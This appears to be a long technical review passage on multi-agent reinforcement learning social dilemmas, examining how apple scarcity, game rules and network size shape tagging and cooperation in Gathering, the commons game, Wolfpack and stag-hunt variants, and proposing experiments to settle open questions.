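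They did find that their detection network recognised less cooperative opponents mainly by how often they fired. This supports using beam-use as a marker of defection, but it does not rule out idle firing. An agent that gives weight to the other player's reward, as the cooperative ones did, loses something whenever a careless shot removes its partner, while a selfish agent loses nothing. A selfish agent would therefore fire more in its spare time even if it had no plan to monopolise the apples.

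Gallego's ten-player version includes a Q-learner that keeps a table of values instead of a neural network. It received extra rewards for cooperating, so it is a poor test of whether scarcity alone leads to conflict. The ten learners together collected 0.77 apples per step, about a sixth of what the map could supply, so apples were hardly scarce for them.

The open-source project *commons game* reimplements Perolat and colleagues' game and includes a modified DQN and a small image-processing network. It provides code for comparing learning methods but reports no test of scarcity.

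The settings of these games differ enough that the same timer can mean very different things:

| Version | Apple supply | Beam | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Fixed timer, which the researchers varied | Straight line, two hits | Varied |
| *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* | 40-step timer | Straight line, two hits | 20 steps |
| Gallego | 25-step timer, about 120 cells for ten players | Two hits | 25 steps |
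| Perolat and colleagues | Faster near other apples | 20 squares long and 5 wide, one hit | 25 steps |
| *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* | Faster in fuller patches | 3 squares long and 3 wide, one hit, four-step wait between shots | 50 steps |

None of the five penalizes players for firing. The model's scarcity threshold of 12.4 assumes ten apple cells and two players, so Gallego's 25-step timer can exceed it without apples being scarce. Gallego's map has about 120 apple cells, so each of its ten players can get up to 0.48 apples per step. Two players on the ten-cell map would get the same share at an N_apple of about 10.4, where they have almost no reason to fight. Comparing scarcity across maps requires the supply per player relative to how fast a player can gather, which the timer alone does not provide.

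Episode length also matters. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* limits training episodes to 100 steps, so a cell on a 40-step timer can yield at most three apples, compared with about 25 in a 1,000-step episode. A tag near the end of such a short episode brings little, because the shooter has no time left to collect apples alone.

The games where regrowth depends on neighbouring apples have no N_apple to vary, since players create scarcity themselves by eating too fast. In the five-player harvest game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), an eaten apple regrows only if others remain nearby, at a speed that depends on its colour and ripeness, but an apple that rots uneaten is soon replaced regardless of what surrounds it. A scarcity experiment there would have to change the growth rules and then measure how many apples players found.

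Differences in the beam also affect the firing rate. The commons beam covers 100 squares and removes a player with one hit, so even a careless shot will often remove someone, and agents can discover the benefits of tagging by accident much sooner than in Gathering. The short beams in the newer games require players to get close, and the wait between shots limits how often they can fire. A rate of 0.1 would be modest in Gathering but close to half the maximum in a game with a four-step wait.

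Smith and colleagues found a flaw in the commons game that let two agents remove each other on the same step, and they changed the rules to prevent this. Before the change, some pairs learned to do it repeatedly, so neither agent collected any apples. If both returned together and fired immediately each time, they would have the highest possible beam-use rate, because they would fire on every step they were in play. A high firing rate can therefore be misleading.

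## Does tagging leave the group worse off?

In Gathering, tagging leaves the two players with fewer apples in total, because fighting takes time and never makes apples grow faster. In the commons game, where players can destroy the supply by picking too fast, some tagging leaves the group with more apples. But agents that learn only from their own rewards tag more than is good for the group, and a few of them can end up with most of the apples.

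### How the 2017 study tested Gathering

Tagging harms the pair if the first dilemma condition, R > P, holds, meaning that two peaceful players collect more than two aggressive ones. Leibo and colleagues could not read these payoffs off the rules, so they estimated them by making trained agents play each other:

1. They trained agents under many combinations of N_apple and N_tagged. They took peaceful policies from settings with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and aggressive policies from settings with scarce apples and long time-outs.
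2. They drew one peaceful and one aggressive policy for each player.
3. They played these policies against each other for an episode and entered each score in a two-by-two table as R, P, S or T, depending on the pairing.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the averages stopped changing.

The result is an *empirical payoff matrix*. The researchers estimated one for each combination of N_apple and N_tagged they tested, then plotted the matrices by greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Most of the Gathering matrices that met the dilemma conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas, so greed and fear both gave agents a reason to attack. The text doesn't give the number of matrices or the share that failed the conditions.

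It also doesn't give the size of the group's loss, but the apple-flow model can give a rough estimate. The table shows how many apples per step the two players collect together, assuming a 25-step time-out and six steps per attack.

| | N_apple = 8 (plentiful) | N_apple = 20 (scarce) |
|---|---|---|
| Both peaceful | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One aggressive | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both aggressive | 0.40 | 0.40 |

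When apples are scarce, one player can pick nearly everything that grows. A tag then mostly moves apples from the victim to the shooter, and the pair loses only a tenth to a fifth of its harvest. When apples are plentiful, the shooter can't pick the victim's share as well as its own, so the pair loses half its harvest or more. The 2017 agents fought least when apples were plentiful.

### Badly adapted policies

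The "cooperators" and "defectors" in these matrices learned in different environments. A peaceful policy trained on a map full of apples has had little practice at avoiding beams. If it faces a skilled attacker on a map with few apples, its low score reflects that inexperience as well as its peacefulness.

If a more experienced peaceful player dodges well enough that each attack takes 12 steps instead of 6, greed in the model at N_apple = 20 falls from 0.15 to 0.09 apples per step and fear falls from 0.15 to 0.12. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and greed disappears only when an attack takes as long as the 25-step time-out it causes. Poor dodging could therefore have exaggerated the payoffs in the 2017 matrices without changing the type of game.

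The opposite mismatch is more worrying for the claim about the group. An aggressive policy learned where apples were scarce may keep firing where they are plentiful, even though a selfish player would score higher there by gathering. Two such policies would score badly together, which lowers P and makes R > P easier to satisfy. Lanctot and colleagues found that policies can also fit their training partners too closely, so an agent may do badly against an unfamiliar opponent whether or not it is aggressive.

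The researchers also excluded policies that used the beam at a moderate rate, which could include one that fires only after its rival has fired. The conclusion about Gathering therefore depends on which policies they chose as well as on the game's rules.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), a later study, shows that badly trained policies can be misleading. It examines a five-player game with mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives one point to the player that eats it, while a green one gives two points that all five players share. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Agents that trained with five players from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, which looks like selfish defection. But agents that trained alone first, with other players joining one at a time, learned to eat more green ones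 and generally earned more for themselves. The agents that ate red mushrooms had failed to learn this better strategy because its benefits came many steps later.

Researchers could test Gathering more fairly by training both kinds of policy on the same map with the same timers. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* did this by changing how much weight agents gave to the other player's reward. Researchers could also train a new agent against each fixed policy and see whether it found a reply that scored higher than both entries in the table.

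### Twelve agents and a supply they can destroy

Perolat and colleagues put 12 DQN agents into the commons game, where apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back once a patch is picked bare.

An agent playing alone learned to harvest apples without destroying the supply. On a small map, where a player moving at random would sometimes eat every apple, its route was close to the best possible one. A lone agent that picks too fast bears the whole loss from slower regrowth, whereas in a group of 12, each agent keeps every apple it picks and all 12 share that loss.

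Because each agent's own score is a poor guide to how the group is doing, Perolat and colleagues used four measures of the group:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and about 0.08 if one of the 12 collects everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, while picking the map bare in the first 200 steps gives about 100.
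- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, with a maximum of 12.

### Plenty, depletion and recovery

At the start of training, the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected nearly as many as it ever would. The agents got no benefit from the beam and soon stopped using it, so peace rose. This phase, which the researchers call *naïvety*, lasted about 900 episodes.

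Meanwhile, the agents were learning to head for dense patches and pick quickly. Around episode 900 they became too good at it, which began the phase the researchers call *tragedy*. At its worst, the agents stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random, leaving every agent worse off despite its greater skill.

Recovery began around episode 1,500, in the phase called *maturity*. Agents first learned to tag when apples were very scarce, because removing another agent left them the few remaining apples. They then learned to tag when apples were less scarce, and later when there were plenty. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

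This sequence supports and complicates the 2017 claim about scarcity. Tagging began under scarcity, which the agents caused themselves, without any change to a timer. But as apples became more plentiful again, the agents tagged more. The last phase alone would suggest that tagging increases with abundance.

One reason may be that a rival in the commons game does harm even when apples are plentiful, because every apple it takes slows regrowth for everyone. Removing the rival can therefore be worthwhile long before the patch is bare. In Gathering, a rival on a full map takes only apples that the shooter would not have had time to collect.

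The comparison with a version of the game without the tagging beam is the best evidence that tagging caused the recovery. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents ended training with much lower sustainability and often emptied the map before the episode ended. If practice alone had taught the agents restraint, those without a beam should have recovered too. The paper shows this comparison only in plots, and its text discusses sustainability without giving figures for the total harvest.

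### Why fewer pickers can mean more apples

Removing players can increase the harvest. For example, suppose a simplified patch has 12 cells, all close enough to count as neighbours. The average number of new apples per step is the number of empty cells times the chance that each regrows.

| Apples hanging | Empty cells | Chance of regrowth per cell | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
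| 7 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If a player picks half an apple per step, as in the apple-flow model, one player can harvest this patch indefinitely. The stock falls to seven apples, where regrowth matches the picking rate. If it falls to six, regrowth speeds up and restores it to seven. Over 1,000 steps the player collects about 500 apples, unless a run of bad luck empties the patch.

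Two players together pick one apple per step, but the patch never grows more than 0.7 apples per step. They strip it in about 20 steps, collecting about 20 apples in total, and nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

If one of the two keeps tagging the other, the total picking rate stays near half an apple per step. The victim picks during the few steps when the attacker is aiming, and the attacker picks during the time-out. The patch survives, and the pair collects far more than it would without tagging. Neither player shows restraint in this example, and the attacker may only want to keep the apples for itself.

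Apples in Gathering return on a fixed timer, so picking them never slows regrowth. Two players therefore always collect at least as many apples as one, and removing a player by tagging can only lower the group's total or leave it unchanged.

### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, used its beam to keep them out, and collected more apples than they did. It generally kept the apple stock healthy inside its territory. The 11 other agents had most of the map and usually stripped it of apples.

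This matches an old argument from economics that an owner who can keep others out has a reason to leave some of the resource to regrow, because the owner will also get the future harvest. In the experiment, the argument held for agents that had no notion of ownership. But one owner's success didn't keep the rest of the group from doing badly.

In a further experiment all 12 agents could tag, and the researchers changed how easy it was to guard an area. They compared four maps:

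| Map | Result |
|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | High inequality, but the early leader's advantage faded |
| One entrance each, with apples closer together in one region | High inequality, and the other agents never caught up with the early leader |
| Walled regions with extra entrances | No lasting advantage for an early leader |
| No interior walls | No lasting advantage for an early leader |

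The early leader was the agent with the highest returns in the first 1,000 episodes. Some agent always leads at that stage, if only by luck, but the lead persisted only on the map with one richer region, where apples also grew back faster because they stood closer together. The first agent to control that region could defend the best territory at a single doorway.

A group's total harvest can therefore recover while most of its members do badly. Tagging might raise efficiency in such a group but lower equality, so whether the group is "worse off" depends on how much weight an observer gives each.

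### How many taggers are best?

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram because a two-by-two matrix can't describe 12 players. The diagram plots the average returns of taggers and non-taggers for every possible number of non-taggers, so a reader can see whether a player would do better to switch, given what the others are doing.

After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers, whatever the number of each. The equilibrium, where no player gains by switching alone, is therefore for all 12 players to tag. But the group's average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers.

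The group therefore did better with some tagging than with none or with universal tagging. This is probably because five taggers remove enough pickers to protect the supply, while 12 spend too much time fighting and in time-out. The benefit also depends on the other players not tagging, so no agent has an individual incentive to stop once five others are tagging.

The diagram looked different earlier in training. After 500 episodes, when apples were still plentiful, each player who switched from tagging to non-tagging lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, another switch lowered the other non-taggers' returns but raised those of the remaining taggers. A new non-tagger probably adds competition in the unguarded areas and removes a threat to the taggers' territories.

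Like the 2017 matrices, the diagrams allow each player only two fixed policies. An equilibrium between "tag" and "don't tag" might not hold if players could also choose to tag only those who take the last apples in a patch.

### The incentive to take too much

Willis and colleagues proposed a way to measure how strong a social dilemma is. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

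R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own reward and n is the number of agents. Agents are completely selfish at s = 1, while at s = 1/n they all receive the same reward and so share one aim. The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. A low s* means that agents must give away much of their reward before the dilemma disappears.

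In the apple-flow model at N_apple = 20, two peaceful players each earn 0.25 apples per step. If only one attacks, it earns 0.40 and its rival earns 0.05. If each player keeps a share s of its apples and gives the rest to the other, the attacker ends up with 0.40s + 0.05(1 − s), which is less than 0.25 only if s is below about 0.57. The same limit applies when a player chooses whether to fight back against an attacker. Peace therefore becomes the better choice only when each player gives away more than about 43% of its apples.

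For the commons game, Willis and colleagues used Commons Harvest from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for multi-agent learning. The game has seven agents, six apple patches and episodes of 2,000 steps. They started training with one agent and added the others one at a time. Groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate everything and collapsed.

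The researchers then made the seven agents share more and more of their rewards. Collective reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward, and 540 when they kept 29%. They therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. At that level, an agent values its own apple about two and a half times as much as one that goes to another agent.

Their Schelling diagram compares greedy harvesters, which typically take the last apple in a patch, with more restrained ones. An agent always earned more by being greedy, but each extra restrained agent raised the group's total. The best group therefore had no greedy members, whereas the best group in Perolat and colleagues' diagram had five taggers. The two results are compatible because the first diagram is about how much agents pick, while the second is about whether they remove each other.

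The collapse at five agents also fits the idea that too many pickers cause the damage. If time-outs lasted 25 steps, a group of seven could keep three members out of play at any moment with about one tag every eight steps. Willis and colleagues point out that, under full sharing, all seven of their agents would be better off if one harvested alone and the other six stood idle.

The self-interest level describes an incentive and doesn't predict how often agents will fire. Agents with a strong incentive to attack may never learn to aim, and agents with a weak one may fire because no other action would earn them more. The study reports harvests but doesn't report tagging.

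Willis and colleagues suggest measuring how the level changes when resources become scarcer, or when agents gain a way to punish each other, but they tried neither. The apple-flow model gives a tentative prediction about scarcity for the two-player game with a fixed timer. The self-interest level is 0.66 at N_apple = 8, 0.60 at 15 and 0.57 at 20, and it stays at 0.57 as apples become scarcer still. Scarcity makes the dilemma worse only until one player can eat everything that grows, because after that it shrinks all four payoffs in proportion. If an experiment found that the level kept falling, that would suggest the model leaves something out, such as the difficulty of finding the last few apples.

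### Exclusion in 2026 work on Harvest

Several 2026 papers use the commons game under the name Harvest, and their results give little evidence that tagging leads to recovery. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, as in the original study, 12 agents could remove each other for 25 steps. Agents that learned only from their own rewards collected their apples earlier in the episode, on average, than agents trained under the paper's two best schemes, in which agents also pass rewards and penalties to each other. However, episodes last only 250 steps, so depletion has less time to affect the agents.

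The clearest case of a missing recovery is in *Gossip Agents*. The average return per agent in its baseline of ten independent DQN agents peaked near 67, fell to about 50 and did not recover, while sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. These agents tagged each other more than any other group in the study, but tagging did not preserve the apples. The baseline does not follow the pattern described by the earlier explanation, which the paper restates, that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors and not from voluntary restraint.

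*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar failure with other learning methods. One group of agents learned from their own rewards alone, and another received an extra penalty for unequal outcomes. Collective reward peaked early in both groups, but by the end of training they were leaving hardly any apples on the map. Equality was high for every method, which is evidence against exclusion, since monopolising territories would have made returns unequal.

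The differences between these studies could explain the missing recovery, although none of them tests this. The run in which Perolat and colleagues saw three phases used a beam ten squares long and five wide, so a single shot could clear a large area. A smaller beam, a roomier map or a shorter training run could each make exclusion not worth the effort, or too hard to discover. Recovery through tagging is so far well supported in one version of the game, and may not occur in others.

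Language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax* also failed to keep their orchards alive. The best team's orchard lasted longest because its agents waited for apples to regrow, not because they excluded others.

Some researchers no longer treat every tag as harmful. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which uses ten agents and 25-step removals, counts an agent as defecting if it zaps others who are not defecting, or if it takes the last remaining apples. Under that rule, an agent may zap another for taking the last apples without counting as a defector. A beam-use rate would count shots at defectors and non-defectors the same.

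*Gossip Agents* tested a reward system built on a similar distinction. Each agent's reputation was added to its reward. Agents lost reputation if others saw them eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing, but they could fire at an agent with a bad reputation without penalty. Average returns rose above 110, more than double the baseline's final level, and the agents tagged each other less.

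The group therefore did better with fewer tags, provided that agents had a reason to hold back and could aim their tags at those who did not. When agents shared opinions across the whole group, they aimed most accurately and collected the most apples, but equality fell. The researchers suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to repair it.

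## Do larger networks make agents more aggressive?

Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, the 2017 study's second game. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that extra units help agents learn whichever behaviour is harder, which fits both games. But they compared only two network sizes, and agents with larger networks could also fire more because they learn sooner or pick apples faster.

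### Two sizes in Gathering

Psychologists have linked cooperation in laboratory dilemmas to personal traits such as trust, concern for future consequences and how much a person values other people's outcomes. DQN agents have no such traits, so Leibo and colleagues varied the agents' settings instead, including the number of hidden units. They trained agents with two network sizes and plotted the average beam-use rate of each against N_apple.

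In the text they specify only the default network, not the two sizes they compared, so it is hard to judge how much a given number of extra units increased firing. They also don't state whether both players in a pair always had networks of the same size, which matters because an agent with a large network might treat a weaker rival differently from an equal one.

In the plain-language account, Leibo and colleagues write that more capable agents tag more often "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". They also describe a plot in which the large network stays above the small one throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. That finding concerns the discount, but if agents have no reason to attack when apples are that abundant, the curves for the two network sizes should also nearly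 meet there.

Both statements can be true if agents with the large network fired only slightly more when apples were abundant. But without a measure of spread between runs, a slight difference between two low averages means little. If the difference was substantial, a wish to monopolise the apples could not explain it, because in the apple-flow model a player gains nothing by starting a fight when N_apple is below 10. The claim that agents with larger networks fire more at every level of scarcity is safest for the scarce half of the plot.

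The beam-use rate counts misses, which somewhat strengthens the result, because better aim alone would make the large network look less aggressive. Suppose both sizes attacked whenever a rival was in play, and the large network hit with every shot while the small one hit with half. The large network would fire two shots in a six-step attack, a rate of 0.33. The small one would need four shots in eight steps, a rate of 0.5. Since the large network actually had the higher rate, it probably attacked more often, unless it also wasted more shots.

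### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey, around a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a fixed capture radius gets a reward. A lone wolf earns r_lone, and if both wolves are within the radius, each earns a larger amount, r_team. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference in reward with a story about scavengers, which can steal a carcass from one wolf more easily than from two.

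They measured defection by the lone-wolf capture rate, which is two minus the average number of wolves present at each capture. If both wolves are present at 70% of captures, the average is 1.7 and the rate is 0.3. The rate ranges from 0, when the wolves always capture together, to 1, when they always capture alone.

The wolves captured prey together more often when the group reward was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Part of the radius effect may be mechanical, because a wider radius counts a second wolf that happens to be nearby. But the wolves did learn to coordinate. Some pairs met first and then hunted side by side, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

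In Wolfpack, the researchers plotted the lone-wolf rate against the ratio of r_team to r_lone for two network sizes. Agents with the larger network had the lower rate, so they hunted together more.

Both Gathering and Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, though Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt. Changing the size of the agents' networks can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same payoff table, so the table alone would not have predicted the difference. Leibo and colleagues regard this as the main argument for studying social dilemmas as games that unfold over time.

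### Which behaviour is harder?

In both games, the harder behaviour depends on the other player. A peaceful agent in Gathering can walk from apple to apple and almost ignore its rival, but an attacker has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only needs to follow the prey, while a wolf that hunts with a partner has to track its partner too. Leibo and colleagues argue that a small network learns the behaviour that ignores the other player, and that a larger one has the capacity to learn the behaviour that responds to it.

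The explanation is attractive because it covers two opposite results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing those results and did not separately measure how difficult each behaviour is. They also concede that the most efficient peaceful play in Gathering takes some coordination, so that two players don't head for the same apple. A larger network could use its extra units for that coordination instead of for aggression.

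The researchers explain another result differently. Agents with a larger replay buffer attacked less, and the researchers suggest this is because extra experience improves dodging more than aiming. But extra hidden units should also help with dodging, since it too depends on a moving opponent. The researchers do not explain why extra units would favour the attacker while extra experience favours the target. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but together they show how easily this type of explanation can fit either result.

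A network may be able to represent a behaviour that it fails to learn. An agent always occupies the same place in its own view and fires straight ahead, so its line of fire is always the same column of up to 15 squares. A single hidden unit could detect a rival there by responding to red and subtracting the other colours, so that grey walls don't trigger it. A network should therefore need very little capacity to represent firing at a rival who is already lined up.

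Getting into line with the rival is harder. In the apple-flow model, the agent spends four of the six steps of an attack getting into position, and during those steps it has to weigh the rival's movements against the apples it is passing up. It also has to learn that attacking leads to more apples many steps later. Success therefore depends on learning as much as on network size, and a small network might be able to represent an aggressive policy that it would never have found by itself.

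The term "cognitive capacity" can obscure the difference between what a network can represent and how it learns. Extra hidden units let a DQN agent fit a more detailed rule for predicting each action's value from the current image, and they may also change how quickly and reliably it learns that rule.

### When the stag moves at random

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) made the cooperative behaviour harder without changing the rewards. They did not vary network size, but their experiment bears on whether difficulty determines which behaviour agents learn.

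Two agents moved around a five-by-five grid that also held a stag and two plants. If both agents stood on the stag's square, each earned 25 points. An agent on a plant's square earned 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. An episode ended once both agents had received a reward of some kind. Unlike the agents in Gathering, these agents saw the exact position of everything on the grid. They learned by proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts a policy directly in small steps, and each learned from its own reward.

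The agents' starting squares were either fixed or random, and the stag's starting square was independently fixed or random. The stag either walked towards the nearest agent or moved at random. The researchers trained five pairs of agents in each of the eight resulting variants.

When the stag walked towards the agents, they learned to hunt together in at least some episodes. When it moved at random, they ended up foraging almost exclusively in three of the four variants. A pair's combined reward rarely exceeded 4 points, compared with 50 for a joint hunt. Yasir and colleagues conclude that a more complex environment makes agents more likely to choose the safe option.

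This broadly fits the difficulty explanation. Two agents can catch a stag that comes to them by waiting near each other, but they have to chase a wandering one together and reach its square at the same moment. Foraging is equally easy in both cases. Agents chose the behaviour that was easier to carry out even though the other was worth far more, as the small networks in Wolfpack seem to have done.

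However, complexity does not fully explain the results. Agents learned to hunt when they started in fixed places and the stag's starting square and movements were both random, but failed when only the stag's movements were random. If the number of random features determined how hard hunting was to learn, we would expect the reverse.

To test whether agents could hunt in the three failed variants, Yasir and colleagues first trained them in a version where foraging earned no points and each step lost them half a point. After 500 rounds, they restored the original rewards and trained the agents for another 500, and the agents kept hunting. The researchers then paired these hunters with each other, and did the same with the agents that had learned only to forage. The table gives the average points per agent and, assuming every episode ended with both agents either hunting together or foraging,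 the share that would have ended in a joint hunt.

| Agents' start | Stag's start | Two hunters | Two foragers | Implied joint hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 15.3 | 2.0 | 58% |
| Random | Fixed | 10.8 | 1.9 | 38% |
| Random | Random | 8.4 | 1.9 | 28% |

Even in the hardest variant, two trained hunters earned more than four times as much as two foragers. A hunter paired with a forager averaged about 0.4 points in that variant, so hunting would earn more than foraging if about one in five partners were also trained hunters. At the start of training, no partners are trained hunters, and an agent that tries to hunt mostly gets hurt.

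The researchers also gave agents in the failed variants twelve times as many rounds of training and tuned settings such as the learning rate, the discount and the amount of exploration, but neither change helped. Agents that trained on the easier version first did learn to cooperate, and they differed only in that earlier practice. For these agents, the obstacle was finding the cooperative behaviour, because they could carry it out once they had learned it.

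This makes it less likely that the small networks in Gathering had too few units for agents to learn to attack. Agents can fail to learn a behaviour because it is difficult, even when their networks have enough units for it. Willis and colleagues found a similar effect in their mushroom game, where agents that first trained alone learned a better strategy than agents that trained in a full group from the start. But neither experiment shows what agents with larger networks would have learned. They might have discovered joint hunting without help, which would support a modified version of the 2017 explanation, in which extra units help agents find difficult behaviours.

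### Small and large networks in other games

Perolat and colleagues compared networks that differed more in size in the commons game. Their small network had one hidden layer of 5 units, and their large network, the default, had two of 32 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the small network has about 6,400 adjustable weights and the large one about 41,700. The small network must compress its whole view from 1,260 numbers to five before choosing among eight actions.

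The researchers put small-network and large-network agents into the same game and drew a Schelling diagram, which plots each group's average return as the number of large-network agents changes. They put the diagram in an appendix without discussing it, so the paper has no stated finding about network size.

The diagram shows how many apples agents collected, not how often they tagged each other, so it cannot show whether larger networks make agents more aggressive. Agents with large networks might earn more by finding dense patches sooner, without tagging anyone. That might hurt the whole group, because agents that collect apples too efficiently strip the map. Adding more large-network agents could then lower everyone's returns even if no agent became more aggressive.

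The commons game would still be a useful test of the difficulty explanation. Its beam is five squares wide and removes a player with one hit, so aiming is much easier than in Gathering. If network size matters because aiming is hard, the gap in tagging between small and large networks should be smaller in the commons game.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared two sizes in a game without a map. Groups of five DQN agents played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round an agent could give up points to reduce another agent's score. Groups learned to cooperate in the version where punishing a defector brought the punisher a net gain. Each agent had separate networks for playing and punishing, plus one for choosing partners in the versions that allowed a choice, and every network had one hidden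 layer of 128 units.

The researchers also tried 64 units. When agents could punish only their own partners, cooperation at the end of training varied much more from run to run with 64 units than with 128, so they chose 128 for its consistency. They did not claim that the larger size made agents cooperate more, and average cooperation could have been the same at both sizes.

In those versions of the game, an agent chose to cooperate or defect after seeing its own last move and its partner's. That makes four situations with two possible actions each, so a table of eight numbers could hold every value the agent needed. A network with 64 units already had far more capacity than the task required, so the 128-unit network can't have done better by learning a more complex strategy. The extra units must have changed the learning itself, perhaps by making the network less sensitive to its random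 starting weights. Network size may have affected learning in Gathering as well.

### Other reasons a larger network might fire more

The larger networks may have fired more only because they learned faster. All agents in the 2017 study trained for the same number of steps, and when the firing rate changed late in training, it almost always rose. An agent that learned slowly would therefore have a lower rate when measured, even if it would eventually have reached the same rate as the others.

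Larger networks may make agents more aggressive because they predict value better. An agent learns to tag only if it predicts a higher value for views without a rival. A small network has to use the same few units to predict the value of apples, walls and rivals, so it may blur the difference between views with and without a rival. The reward for tagging would then do little or nothing to raise the predicted value of firing. This is close to the 2017 explanation, except that the difficulty is in valuing an attack instead of carrying one out.

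A better gatherer makes apples scarcer for both players because it can eat more of what grows. In the apple-flow model, suppose that agents with large networks can each pick up to 0.5 apples per step, and agents with small networks up to 0.25. At N_apple = 20, the map supplies 0.5 apples per step. Two small-network agents would each get all they could pick, so removing a rival would gain an agent nothing and lose it 1.5 apples in time. Two large-network agents would each get only half of what they could pick, and a successful tag would gain an agent 4.75 apples net. On that map, only the large-network agents would have a reason to fire, even if both kinds aimed equally well.

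Faster picking has no obvious bearing on Wolfpack, where agents don't compete for a limited supply. The explanation based on difficulty has the advantage of accounting for both games. But the effect of network size could have different causes in the two games, so the reversal in Wolfpack does not show that difficulty with aiming held back the small networks in Gathering.

Random variation in learning can change which behaviour agents settle on, as well as making the average less precise. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) gives an example with a different learning rule. Without randomness in learning, at most 40 to 50% of starting points led to lasting cooperation. In simulations with noisy learning, the figure was 80 to 100%. If a small network learns more noisily than a large one, as the results with 64 and 128 units weakly suggest, the two could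 have different average firing rates for that reason alone. In Gathering, the noise might favour either peace or fighting, and it is hard to predict which.

With a small number of runs, the difference could also be due to chance. Suppose one pair in five with small networks learns to fight, and two pairs in five with large networks do. With five runs of each, the small networks would produce at least as many fighting pairs as the large ones about 36% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 80 runs of each size. The 2017 result held across several levels of scarcity, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but separate training runs at each level would be stronger evidence than repeated measurements of the same few agents.

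### Experiments that could decide

A good first experiment would train networks of many sizes, for instance 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 units per layer, with dozens of runs at each size. Seven sizes, unlike two, would let researchers tell a steady rise in aggression from a jump at some minimum size or a rise followed by a fall. A jump would fit the idea that attacking requires a certain capacity, particularly if the jump moved to a different size when aiming became easier. Researchers should vary the number of layers separately, because adding a layer changes more than the number of units.

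Researchers should count tags and hits as well as shots, and measure how many apples an agent of each network size collects when it plays alone. They could then test the picking-speed explanation by choosing N_apple for each size so that apples were equally scarce relative to what the agents could pick. If the gap in firing disappeared, faster picking had caused it.

Training the small-network agents for ten times as many steps would test whether they were merely slow to learn. The researchers could record the firing rate during training and would need to continue until it stopped changing. They would also need to use the same exploration schedule for both sizes, so that the small networks didn't fire randomly for longer than the large ones.

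A more revealing test would record what an aggressive large network saw and did over many episodes, then train a small network to choose the same actions. If the copy could not tag rivals nearly as often as the original, the small network lacked capacity. If it could, the researchers would let it continue learning from its own rewards. If it kept attacking, that would show that small networks can benefit from aggression but rarely discover it, much as Yasir and colleagues' agents could hunt after training on an easier version. If it stopped, that would suggest that attacking did not increase its rewards, perhaps because it picked apples too slowly.

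The game could also help with aiming. If the beam hit any visible rival automatically, attacking would no longer require skill, and under the 2017 explanation small and large networks should fire at similar rates. The explanations predict different results across these tests:

| Cause of the gap | Small network trains longer | Small network copies the attacker | Beam aims itself |
|---|---|---|---|
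| Too few units to attack well | Gap stays | Copy tags rarely | Gap closes |
| Slower learning | Gap closes | Copy tags often and continues | Gap narrows |
| Slower picking | Gap stays unless picking improves | Copy tags often, then stops | Gap stays |

Automatic aim would also let researchers measure difficulty directly. They could remove the apples, give agents one point per tag, and look for the smallest network that learned to hit a moving rival. They could do the same for apple picking with the beam switched off. If tagging needed more units than picking, the 2017 explanation would rest on a measurement instead of a judgement about which task seems harder. The same test in Wolfpack would compare catching the prey alone with catching it as a pair.

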